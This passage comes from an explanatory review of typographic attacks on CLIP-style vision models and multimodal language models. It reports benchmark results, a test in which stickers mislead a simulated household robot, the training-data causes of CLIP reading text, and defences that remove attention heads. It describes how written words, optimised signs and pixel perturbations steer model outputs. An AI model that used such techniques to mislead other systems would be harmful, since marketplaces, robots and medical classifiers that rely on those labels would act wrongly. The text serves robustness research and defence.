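OpenAI's original models were the most vulnerable at every size, which matters because many products and multimodal language models build on them. Network design can't be the main reason, because a ViT-L/14 trained on CommonPool, a large collection of pictures and captions from the web, scored 74.68% against the handwritten notes, 34 percentage points more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

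To look at training data more closely, Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team had trained on ten datasets. Accuracy on images with handwritten notes ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. The models trained on the two LAION datasets both scored about 69%, although one dataset is several times larger than the other. Models trained on versions of CommonPool scored highest, including 88.72% for the unfiltered version.

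The ranking is uncertain because the models also differ in how much training they had. The CommonPool models in this comparison had processed about 1 billion examples, while the LAION-2B model had processed about 34 billion. DataComp, a filtered version of CommonPool, gave 80.10% at the smaller scale and 68.39% at about 13 billion examples. Longer training may make a model better at reading words in images.

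One comparison, which used the same starting collection and the same amount of training, avoids this problem. Filtering CommonPool to keep only the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored as a good match lowered accuracy from 88.72% to 71.15%. Choosing data with OpenAI's model seems to have passed on some of that model's weakness.

Qraitem and colleagues, by contrast, found that curating the training data had minimal effect on the success of their attacks. Both findings may hold, because a search for whatever text or logo works best on a model could succeed on nearly all models, even if they differ in how they respond to the same sticky note.

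Smaller patches generally made vision transformers more vulnerable. Among the LAION models, ViT-B/32 scored 74.68% and ViT-B/16, which is the same size but has smaller patches, scored 69.16%. Three of the four models with 14-pixel patches scored 62% to 63%, while the largest, ViT-bigG/14, scored 70.89%. Smaller patches probably preserve more of the shape of small letters. Across all 99 models, the number of parameters had no noticeable relationship with vulnerability.

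SigLIP models did better than CLIP models trained on the same captions, averaging 75.80% to CLIP's 69.04%, but each average covers only two models. The two smaller models differed by one point and the two larger ones by more than 12, so it's hard to say how much SigLIP's training method helps. OpenAI's convolutional models averaged 35.76%, somewhat worse than its transformers at 43.63%.

Average accuracy fell steadily as the note took up more of the photograph. An attacker can therefore succeed more often by using a larger, more conspicuous note, much as a larger perturbation budget makes pixel changes more effective but easier to see. However, people can read even a small note if they look at it.

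### Multimodal language models

Westerhoff and colleagues also showed the photographs to 12 multimodal language models. They asked each model which entity the picture showed and offered the object and the written word as options (a) and (b), in random order.

| Model | No word | Handwritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.09% | 39.50% | 59 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 39 |
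| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 41 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% | 39 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 47 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 3 |

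The "B" figures give the size of the language model in billions of parameters. Larger models in a family usually did better, but Gemma 3 got worse from 4B to 12B before improving at 27B. Llama 3.2 Vision lost twice as many points as the much smaller LLaVA 34B.

All four LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the 336-pixel input, the encoder that scored 33.85% on its own. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that LLaVA inherits its weakness from this encoder, but their follow-up test gives little support for that. They trained a new version of an older LLaVA model with an encoder that scored 74.76% on its own. The handwriting lowered the model's accuracy by about 42 points with the original encoder and about 44 with the new one. They used only one small language model and did not tune the training, so a better encoder might still help under other conditions.

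The language model affects how much a misleading word lowers the score. With the same encoder, LLaVA 34B lost 14 points while the 8B version lost 59. The larger models were also better at reading text in pictures, so a model can read well and still resist a misleading word.

Synthetic text is a worse substitute for handwriting on multimodal models than it was on CLIP-style models. Overall, it succeeded about as often as handwriting, but when a handwritten word fooled a multimodal model, the synthetic version fooled it only about 62% of the time.

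OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so these results describe the commercial models of 2024 and 2025. Current models may do at least as well on this test, since a drop of three points leaves little room for improvement, although newer models were not consistently harder to fool with pixel changes. A sticky note with two possible answers is also a simple test, and it doesn't show how well a model handles text that an attacker has tuned to the model or blended into the scene.

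### A household robot

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this kind of attack on a simulated household robot that has to find a requested object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. They placed a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route.

The robot's software crops the camera image around each object it detects, and CLIP compares each crop with the request. If the best match has a similarity above 0.28, the robot treats that item as the requested object and records it on a 3D map of the home. Iranmanesh and Liu chose this threshold because the wrong objects they looked at scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the right ones 0.28 to 0.30. They report that a sticker with the object's name scores in the same range as the object, so no threshold can exclude the sticker without also excluding the object.

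Without any sticker, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and got as far as the final placement in another 49. In most of the others, it never found the object. Iranmanesh and Liu used only those 59 tasks, so that they could attribute any change to the sticker. With the sticker, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%), and in seven of those 40 it also completed the delivery.

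In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot took the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot took the knife instead. The map made the errors persist, because the robot didn't check the label again before grasping. It sometimes explored for several seconds after seeing the sticker and then came back for it.

The experiment shows that one wrong label can affect a robot's later decisions, but 67.8% is not an estimate for household robots in general. The original software identified objects without CLIP and was not vulnerable to written words. Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP step to represent other robots that rely on such models. They confirmed that stickers can mislead one of these, a navigation system called EmbCLIP, but did not give a success rate. They describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, but they placed each sticker to be as visible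 as possible and closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. A visitor who placed a sticker at random would presumably succeed less often.

Attackers can also make the attack more effective by designing the sign more carefully. Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, an attack on robots controlled by multimodal language models, which tunes both the wording and the appearance of a sign. It succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with real robotic vehicles. They also cite SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan text that suits its surroundings, so that people who see it won't find it suspicious.

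### Does a written word count as an attack?

Fort doubts that stickers count as traditional adversarial attacks, and there is a good case for that view. When a dog has a sticker reading "B I R D" on it, the word is part of the picture, and someone writing a caption might well mention it. CLIP may detect both the dog and the word, and give a wrong answer only because none of the available labels describes a dog with a sticker on it.

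CLIP seems to treat writing as evidence about the picture, which helps when the writing is true. When Fort put stickers with the correct names on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. In one of Goh and colleagues' examples, printing "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua raised CLIP's score for "pizza" to 83.7%, but "Chihuahua" still ranked third out of 1,000 labels.

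The LLaVA results are stronger evidence. The 34B model chose the object in 84.85% of the photographs with handwritten notes, while its image encoder alone chose it in only 33.85%. The encoder's output must therefore have kept information about the object for many of the photographs that the encoder mislabelled. However, LLaVA's language model receives separate features for each patch of the picture, while zero-shot classification compresses the whole picture into one embedding, which could lose some of that information.

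CLIP can give the wrong label a high probability even when the picture matches the correct label as well as before. For example, if the note on the apple raises the similarity for "iPod" from 0.22 to 0.30 and leaves "apple" at 0.25, CLIP would give "iPod" a probability of about 99% at the usual temperature. In contrast, the gradient-based attack in the experiment by Waseda and colleagues removed most of the pictures' match with their correct labels.

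But the forced choice can't explain every error. The robot compared each object with a single request and could have rejected them all for scoring below the threshold, yet it accepted a piece of paper with the word "cup" on it as a cup. A person with the same instructions would read the word and still know that the paper wasn't a cup.

How much the success rates mean depends on the choice of labels. SCAM always offers the written word as one of two answers, which gives the attacker a considerable advantage. A shop that sorts photographs of fruit would have no reason to include "iPod" in its list, and a note reading "iPod" might then do nothing. The attacker has to know or guess a label that the product uses. Goh and colleagues' attacks also succeeded with 1,000 labels, but they had the full list and could select the words that worked.

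The main reply to Fort is that the consequences are the same as in any other targeted attack. Suppose a marketplace uses CLIP to block photographs of weapons, and a seller gets one through by writing a harmless word beside the weapon. The seller has obtained the wrong classification they chose in advance, and it makes little difference to the marketplace whether the encoder also registered the weapon.

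In the Stroop test, people take longer and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP similar pictures and found a very high error rate. A person can slow down and remember that the question is about the colour, but CLIP takes the same time over every picture, and a user can specify which feature matters only through the wording of the labels.

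Better wording might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that more informative prompts reduce the effect of written words on multimodal language models. A CLIP user could similarly add "an apple with a note that reads iPod" to the labels. If the objection is right, this label should score higher than plain "iPod" because it describes the whole picture.

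A general warning seems less useful than a fuller description. When Westerhoff and colleagues added an instruction to their prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks, the models' accuracy hardly changed. Fuller descriptions are also limited in CLIP, because the user has to write the labels before seeing the pictures and can't anticipate every word an attacker might choose. The note still works against a product with a fixed list of labels, even if the encoder has detected the apple.

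## How CLIP comes to read text inside images

CLIP learned to read text in images, though OpenAI didn't set out to teach it to. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. "Reading" here means only that the model gives a picture of a word an embedding close to that of the same word as text. CLIP's training rewards this because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture.

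### Captions that repeat the picture's text

Suppose one of CLIP's training batches contains 200 book covers, each captioned with its title. A model that only recognises books can narrow the choice to 200 captions. At best, it gives the right one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of log 200, or about 5.3. If the model can also match the printed title with the title in the caption, the loss falls to almost zero.

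For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hand-checked 500 image-caption pairs from LAION, the web collection used to train many OpenCLIP models. In about 40% of the pairs, text in the picture matched the caption, and in about half of those (20.7% of all pairs), nothing else in the picture did.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B. They found text in 54.6% of them, and a third of all the pictures contained at least one exact word from their caption. Overall, about 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% counting near-matches to allow for the software's misreadings.

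Lin and colleagues then measured how much this text contributes to CLIP's similarity scores. Pictures with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions. Painting over the text lowered this to 0.297, while painting over areas where other pictures had text lowered it only to 0.326. The text therefore added about 0.03, as much as the gap between "apple" and "iPod" in the earlier invented example.

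CLIP's similarity scores also affect what later models learn. LAION includes only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored at about 0.28 or higher, so a picture that repeated its caption was more likely to be included. In CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared in the pictures. The two collections differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the SCAM result that filtering with OpenAI's model made new models easier to mislead.

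### Training without the text

If captions teach CLIP to read, removing pictures that contain text from its training data should make it worse at reading. Lin and colleagues trained small models on different parts of LAION-2B and tested them with words printed on a blank background. Models trained only on pictures with text gave the printed words the highest similarity to the matching text, but were much worse at recognising objects. A convolutional model trained on 12 million of these pairs scored 12.9% on ImageNet, compared with 36.0% when trained on randomly selected pairs and 40.9% when trained on pairs without text in the picture.

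Repeating a picture's text in its caption seems to do more harm than the text itself. In a smaller test with three million pairs, every picture contained text. The model scored 19.3% on ImageNet when none of that text appeared in the captions, close to the 20.4% for a random selection of pairs. It scored 1.2% when every caption word also appeared in the picture.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on typographic attacks directly in *Less is More* (2023). They started with 1.1 billion image-text pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image, and trained the same model on different versions of this dataset for the same number of steps. For the attack, they printed a wrong label on each of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, usually the label that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one.

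| Training pictures for ViT-B/16 | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet with a wrong label printed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66% | 35.73% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% |
| All 1.1 billion, with text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.77% | 68.78% |

The printed word lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 33 percentage points, but it lowered the accuracy of the model trained on pictures without text by only two. The random selection rules out the smaller number of pictures as the reason. A larger model, ViT-L/14, improved by a similar amount, from 41.50% to 74.55%. This is strong evidence that pictures with text in the training data cause most of the weakness.

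Blurring helped much less, even though Cao and colleagues blurred the text until people couldn't read it. One possible reason is that the detection software missed some words, especially in pictures where it found others, and the missed words would still match the captions.

Maini and colleagues argue against discarding every picture with text, since a picture of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" still shows what a wine bottle looks like. They covered the text, recalculated each picture's similarity to its caption and discarded the lowest-scoring half. In their largest test, this raised a small model's ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 25.8%. They didn't test typographic attacks. A model trained this way may still learn to read, because many of the remaining pictures contain text that repeats their captions.

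### When reading appears during training

Object recognition improves gradually from the start of CLIP's training, but the ability to read text in images appears quite suddenly. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, turned 3,000 captions into pictures of text and regularly tested whether CLIP models in training could match each picture to the right caption. The models became able to do this after about 200 million training examples, whether the full run used 256 million or 1.28 billion. In 114 public models of various designs, the ability appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%.

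About a dozen models in the SCAM tests, all trained on relatively little data, lost almost no accuracy when images contained written words, perhaps because they had not yet learned to read. Park and colleagues suggest that training favours general visual features first and symbols later. Their experiments show this order but not the reason for it.

They also tested whether a model could match an image of a written caption to a photograph of the scene it describes. ViT-B/16 did this only about 10% of the time, even after training on more than a billion examples, but it matched the image of the caption to the same caption as text over 70% of the time. So a model can match written words to text without closely linking them to the appearance of what they describe. This is enough for a typographic attack, because zero-shot classification compares the image with text labels, not with other images.

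*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reports that flipping a picture horizontally greatly reduces CLIP's ability to read the text in it while preserving what the picture shows. CLIP's training didn't include flipped copies, so little in it taught the model to read mirrored words.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

The image encoder itself links some written words to the things they name. A neuron is a single unit in the network whose output, or activation, depends on the input. OpenAI studied CLIP's neurons by looking at which pictures activated each one most strongly and by using gradients to generate pictures that activated it even more. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI called such units multimodal neurons and compared them with a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress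 Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

The finance neuron, number 1330, explains why CLIP classified the dog in the earlier example as a piggy bank. Dollar signs activate this neuron, as do photographs of piggy banks, so printing dollar signs over a dog gives a classifier the same evidence as a photograph of a piggy bank.

This is compatible with the weak matches Park and colleagues found between written captions and photographs. They used whole captions and required the right photograph to rank first, while a neuron can respond to a single word and a broad theme. OpenAI also studied a convolutional model, while Park and colleagues studied transformers. Neurons like these explain why a word can count as evidence for an object, but not how the word's effect travels through the network.

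### Finding the heads that pass on the word

In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced how five OpenCLIP vision transformers read text inside images. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Dyslexify*, the name of their method.

A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the class token, which becomes the embedding of the whole picture. In every layer, several attention heads copy information between these vectors. Each head adds to the class token a weighted average of information from the patches and the class token itself. A word in the picture can therefore influence the label only if some heads copy information about it from the patches to the class token.

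Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where CLIP reads text inside images. They printed random wrong labels on pictures from ImageNet-100 and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Each probe used only a weighted sum of the token's values plus a bias, $w^{\top}h_\ell(x) + b$, where $h_\ell(x)$ is the class token after layer $\ell$.

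The word probe was more than 99% accurate at the last layer of all five models. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, while the object probe improved gradually throughout. Attention layers generally raised the accuracy of both probes, and the layers between them tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues focused on the attention heads.

They then scored each head by how much of its attention went to text. They printed words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained them. If $A_t(x)$ is the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$, its typographic attention score is the text's share of the weight on all patches, averaged over the $N$ pictures:

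$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

A head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.21. In ViT-B, the average was 0.27, but a few heads scored around three times as high. All of these heads were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise sharply only after them.

### Shifting their attention

A high score shows where a head's attention goes, but not that the head causes wrong labels. To test this, Hufe and colleagues changed how the selected heads divided their weight. They set the class token's weight on itself to a chosen value α and scaled the patch weights to add up to 1 − α:

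$$A' = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_2}{\sum_t A_t},\; \ldots\right]$$

Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the class token, 0.6 on the patches with text and 0.1 on the other patches. Setting the class token's weight α to 0.9 leaves 0.1 for all the patches, of which the text patches get about 0.09. The head then passes on much less information about the word, although the picture hasn't changed.

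Raising α lowered the probability of the printed label and raised that of the correct one. Lowering α did the opposite, which strengthened the attack. These opposite effects are good evidence that these heads help cause the wrong labels.

The heads seem to do something similar on their own when a picture has no text. Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B and found that it put more weight on the image patches when they printed a word on the picture. It also did so for a group of ordinary photographs, many of which had watermarks or copyright notices.

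### Removing the heads

To remove a head, Hufe and colleagues set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patches unchanged. They went through the heads in order of score, checking accuracy on ordinary pictures and allowing it to fall by up to about one percentage point. This needed no further training. The table shows the revised results, with the last column giving accuracy at picking the right word for a picture of text from a short list.

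| Model | Heads removed | ImageNet-100 with printed words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 46.94% to 66.84% | 74.36% to 75.00% | 55.5% to 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 51.90% to 72.22% | 79.76% to 79.52% | 65.8% to 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 54.08% to 75.34% | 83.74% to 83.40% | 63.5% to 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 46.70% to 68.76% | 83.24% to 82.58% | 65.1% to 51.4% |
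| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 61.90% to 78.64% | 85.06% to 84.72% | 74.8% to 54.5% |

Removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 22.06 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 by less than one point. Accuracy fell slightly more elsewhere, with ViT-L losing 1.17 points on pictures of food and 1.74 on aircraft. On three collections of photographs with words on sticky notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Hufe and colleagues had found the heads using printed words, so CLIP probably processes handwriting with much the same heads.

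They also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, printed labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

The selected heads don't account for the whole effect. When Hufe and colleagues blurred the printed words before giving the pictures to the model, all five models gained more accuracy than they did from removing heads. Removing heads achieved 92% of blurring's gain in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G. Some information about the word presumably still reaches the class token through other heads. The list of heads also depends on the selection procedure. In the first version of the paper, Hufe and colleagues removed 59 heads from ViT-bigG, more than twice as many as in the revised version, and accuracy rose slightly less.

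Later work supports the main finding. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by both where their attention went and how much extra attention to the text would change their output. In ViT-H/14, shifting the attention of four heads cut the share of RTA-100 photographs that the model labelled with the written word from 42.0% to 27.1%. Shifting the attention of 15 heads cut it to 15.4%.

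The same group points out in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) that Hufe and colleagues didn't check what information the heads took from the text patches. To find out, the group broke each head's output into simpler features and looked at which pictures activated them. In some heads, most features responded to pictures that had little in common except similar printed text. Shifting these heads' attention away from the text patches also weakened the attack.

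### What the heads leave unexplained

These experiments locate a route by which written words change CLIP's labels. They don't explain why CLIP is sensitive to invisible perturbations, and none of them tested such perturbations on a model without the heads that pass on words. CLIP's ability to read is unlikely to be the main cause of this sensitivity, because similar perturbations fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which never learn from captions. A gradient-based attack also doesn't need those heads, because it can use any part of the network that affects the label.

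The two kinds of attack could still work together. Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker could design pictures that make these heads pay more attention to the patches, which would strengthen the effect of a written word. They didn't test attacks adapted to their method, arguing that an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker could try many words and positions and keep those that work.

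The findings also apply less well to multimodal language models, most of which use the features of every patch, not just the class token. When Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off text-related heads in the image encoders of seven such models, average accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by less than two points in every model. The language model can probably still get the word from the patches.

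### What a model loses when it cannot read

Removing the heads lowered the models' accuracy on the reading test in the table. ViT-B and ViT-L lost about 30 points, roughly half their accuracy, and the larger models lost 12 to 20. Hufe and colleagues call the altered models "dyslexic" and advise against using them where reading is useful. For example, a shop that sorts books by their covers needs a model that can read the titles, which are often the only thing that distinguishes one cover from another.

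Training without text has a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of BLIP, a model that can write captions and answer questions, on three million image-caption pairs, one with text in the pictures and one without. The version trained without text found the right caption for ordinary photographs 66.5% of the time, against 58.5% for the version trained with text. But when the captions depended on reading text in the picture, it found the right one only 48.7% of the time, against 81.4%.

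Cao and colleagues would leave reading to separate text-recognition software. A product could then treat what a picture shows separately from what is written in it, but its developers would still have to decide which to trust when the two disagree.

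## Success rates of the attacks on the same models

Most of the success rates so far come from different models, pictures and perturbation budgets, so they don't show whether a written word works better than, for example, a query attack. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, ran written-word, query, gradient and transfer attacks on the same six versions of OpenAI's CLIP. Their benchmark, RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot"), is two years old and covers only OpenAI's early models, but no later benchmark seems to have combined all four kinds of attack. Newer test sets, such as the one Liu, Ye and colleagues made in 2026 by running 5,000 ImageNet photographs through an image-editing model, contain only written-word attacks.

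### The RoZ benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran ten untargeted pixel attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Four attacks (FGSM, BIM, MIM and DeepFool) used the target model's gradients. Another four used perturbations computed on ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The last two, NES and SPSA, could only query the target. All the attacks except FGSM and DeepFool ran for 12 steps.

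For the written words, Wang and colleagues picked a random wrong label for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and printed it at the same eight positions in the same font. They call the result ImageNet-T. They made CIFAR-10-T the same way from the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, but with four copies of the word because the pictures are small.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with the share of correct answers lost in brackets.

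| CLIP model | No attack | BIM, own gradients | NES, queries only | BIM from ResNet-152 | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59.85% | 0% (100%) | 30.50% (49%) | 54.30% (9%) | 22.61% (62%) |
| ResNet101 | 62.32% | 0% (100%) | 36.20% (42%) | 56.70% (9%) | 25.25% (59%) |
| ResNet50x4 | 66.28% | 0% (100%) | 37.60% (43%) | 60.40% (9%) | 27.14% (59%) |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.67% | 0% (100%) | 49.00% (31%) | 64.60% (9%) | 27.99% (60%) |
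| ViT-B/32 | 63.40% | 0% (100%) | 41.00% (35%) | 62.80% (1%) | 45.06% (29%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.94% | 0% (100%) | 42.80% (36%) | 64.60% (3%) | 45.59% (32%) |

The gradient attack had the highest success rate on every model, and the transfer attack had the lowest. The written-word attack succeeded far more often than NES on the four convolutional models and slightly less often on the two transformers.

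### Converting between success measures

The figures in brackets come from the accuracy before the attack, $A_0$, and the accuracy under it, $A_1$:

$$\text{share of correct answers lost} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

For the written word on ViT-B/16, the formula gives (66.94 − 45.59) / 66.94, or about 32%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) also counts only initially correct pictures for untargeted attacks, so the formula gives the same success rate unless the attack also turns some wrong answers into right ones. In that case, the formula slightly understates the success rate.

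For a targeted attack, Dong and colleagues count all the pictures, including those that the model already got wrong. This explains why, on ViT-B/16, the written word lowered accuracy by only 21.35 points although CLIP gave the written label for 25.07% of the pictures. Out of every 100 pictures, CLIP first labelled about 67 correctly and 33 wrongly. With the words added, it gave about 46 the correct label, 25 the written one and 29 some other wrong label. So unless the words also corrected some mistakes, CLIP had already mislabelled about four of the 25.

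Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how much control the attacker has. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-T, but ViT-B/32 predicted the written label only 13.07% of the time, about half as often as ViT-B/16. The convolutional models predicted it 38% to 50% of the time. These rates, from Wang and colleagues, are a better guide to how well an untested word would work than the 95.4% that Goh and colleagues got with "trash", because Wang and colleagues didn't select words that worked.

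### How far to trust the ranking

The accuracy under a pixel attack was measured on 1,000 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The transfer attack's loss of 2.3 points on ViT-B/16 is within that margin. For the written words, the margin is less than half a point. The accuracy before the attack is also slightly uncertain, because the paper gives 66.94% for ViT-B/16 in one place and 68.43% in another. With the higher figure, the losses would be 37% for NES, 6% for the transfer attack and 33% for the word, so the order wouldn't change.

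The bigger problem is that NES had few queries. Wang and colleagues took their attack settings from Dong and colleagues, who used 100 pairs of queries per step, so twelve steps would take about 2,400 queries. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 20,000, and NES then cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 0.0% at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that NES, at about 13/255, gave all 1,000 ImageNet pictures the label that the classifier had ranked least likely, but the median picture took between 14,815 and 20,222 queries. NES succeeded on every picture at three very different strengths of the random noise, so the number of queries is a likelier reason for its weak result in RoZ than the noise setting. With more queries, NES might well have beaten the written word on every model.

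ResNet-152 was a poor surrogate for CLIP in the transfer attack. Wang and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a ResNet50 trained, like ResNet-152, on ImageNet labels. That model lost 26% of its correct answers, nearly three times the share that CLIP's ResNet50 lost. Inkawhich and colleagues, using a budget of 16/255, found that perturbations computed on other CLIP models transfer far better to CLIP.

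Wang and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. For ViT-B/16, the median was about a quarter of 1/255 for BIM using the model's own gradients, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The median was 3/255 for NES and 56/255 for BIM using gradients from ResNet-152, and a perturbation of 56/255 would be obvious to anyone.

RoZ also gives evidence on whether CLIP-style models are easier to attack than ordinary classifiers. Gradient attacks defeat both, but NES made 36% of the correct answers from CLIP's ViT-B/16 wrong and only 10% of those from the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, on the same pictures and with the same settings. This agrees with what Botocan and colleagues found for attacks on a few pixels.

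### Reading the word or losing sight of the object

Eight printed words also cover part of the picture, which could cause mistakes even in a model that can't read. The ImageNet-trained models provide a check because they never learned from captions. On ImageNet-T, the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 fell from 84.20% to 80.05%, a loss of about 5% of its correct answers. It gave the written label for 0.02% of the pictures, which is what chance would produce, since about 20% of its answers were wrong and each picture had 999 possible wrong labels.

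If covering the picture hurts CLIP about as much as it hurts the ImageNet-trained model, it accounts for roughly 5 of the 32 percentage points CLIP lost, and reading the words accounts for the rest. Results on ordinary image damage suggest that covering may hurt CLIP somewhat more. Averaged over 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost 36% of its correct answers, and the ImageNet-trained one lost 29%.

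On CIFAR-10-T, covering the object with text matters much more. The ImageNet-trained ResNet50 got only 13.90% of the pictures right, but it chose the written word just 8.16% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels whenever it erred would have given about 9.6%. The model couldn't make out the object, but its accuracy alone would have suggested that the word had misled it.

### Why ten labels gave 90% and a thousand gave 25%

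CLIP's ViT-B/16 chose the written label for 89.84% of the pictures in CIFAR-10-T, compared with 25.07% in ImageNet-T. The number of labels may explain the difference. ImageNet-T has 1,000, so a printed "goldfinch" may also raise the scores of other small birds, and one of them may score highest. CIFAR-10-T has only ten, and less than 1% of CLIP's predictions on it were neither the correct label nor the written one.

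A direct test of this would change the label list while keeping the lettering the same. Azuma and Matsui (2023) came close to such a test in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. They scaled and cropped the pictures from ten collections to 224 by 224 pixels, wrote one wrong label at a random place on each picture in letters of 20 to 40 points, and tested CLIP ViT-B/32. The table shows five of the collections.

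| Collection | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the word | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 10 | 42.98% | 4.86% | 89% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 87.35% | 58.95% | 33% |
| Caltech101 | About 100 | 88.64% | 63.97% | 28% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 58.72% | 21.02% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 62.02% | 39.10% | 37% |

CLIP lost by far the most accuracy with the shortest list of labels, but there is no clear pattern beyond that, since it lost more with 1,000 labels than with 37. How well CLIP recognised the pictures before the word was added seems to matter at least as much as the number of labels. It already struggled with satellite pictures and with telling car models apart, so the correct label probably scored only slightly higher than the others, which would make it easier for the word to change the answer.

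By that reasoning, written words should be fairly ineffective on CIFAR-10, because CLIP classifies nearly nine in ten of its pictures correctly. The best remaining explanation for the 89.84% is the size of the pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. A legible capital letter needs perhaps five pixels of height, which is 16% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only about 2% of a picture 224 pixels high. When a program enlarges the small picture for CLIP, the letters become easy to read while the object stays blurred. The labels probably help the attack too. CIFAR-10's are short, common words such as "dog" and "ship", while ImageNet-T includes "agaric" and "mortarboard", which captions rarely contain.

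No proper experiment has separated these causes, though it would be easy to run one, for instance by testing CIFAR-10-T with 990 extra labels. Until then, 89.84% is best read as the success rate for large words on tiny pictures. An attacker using ordinary photographs and a long label list could expect a rate closer to 25.07%.

### Putting both attacks on the same picture

RoZ compares the attacks when each is used alone. Fort combined them on the CIFAR-10 pictures with handwritten stickers described earlier, two days after OpenAI published its post on typographic attacks. Stickers with the correct names had raised CLIP's accuracy to 100%, but a small gradient-based perturbation could still make CLIP give the pictures any other label, typically in fewer than 100 steps.

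The earlier apple example shows why. Suppose a note reading "apple" raises the similarity for "apple" by 0.05, which widens its lead over "iPod" from 0.03 to 0.08. The note doesn't make the pixels less influential, so a gradient step of 1/255 would still shift the gap by 0.059, and a budget of 2/255 would be enough to reverse it.

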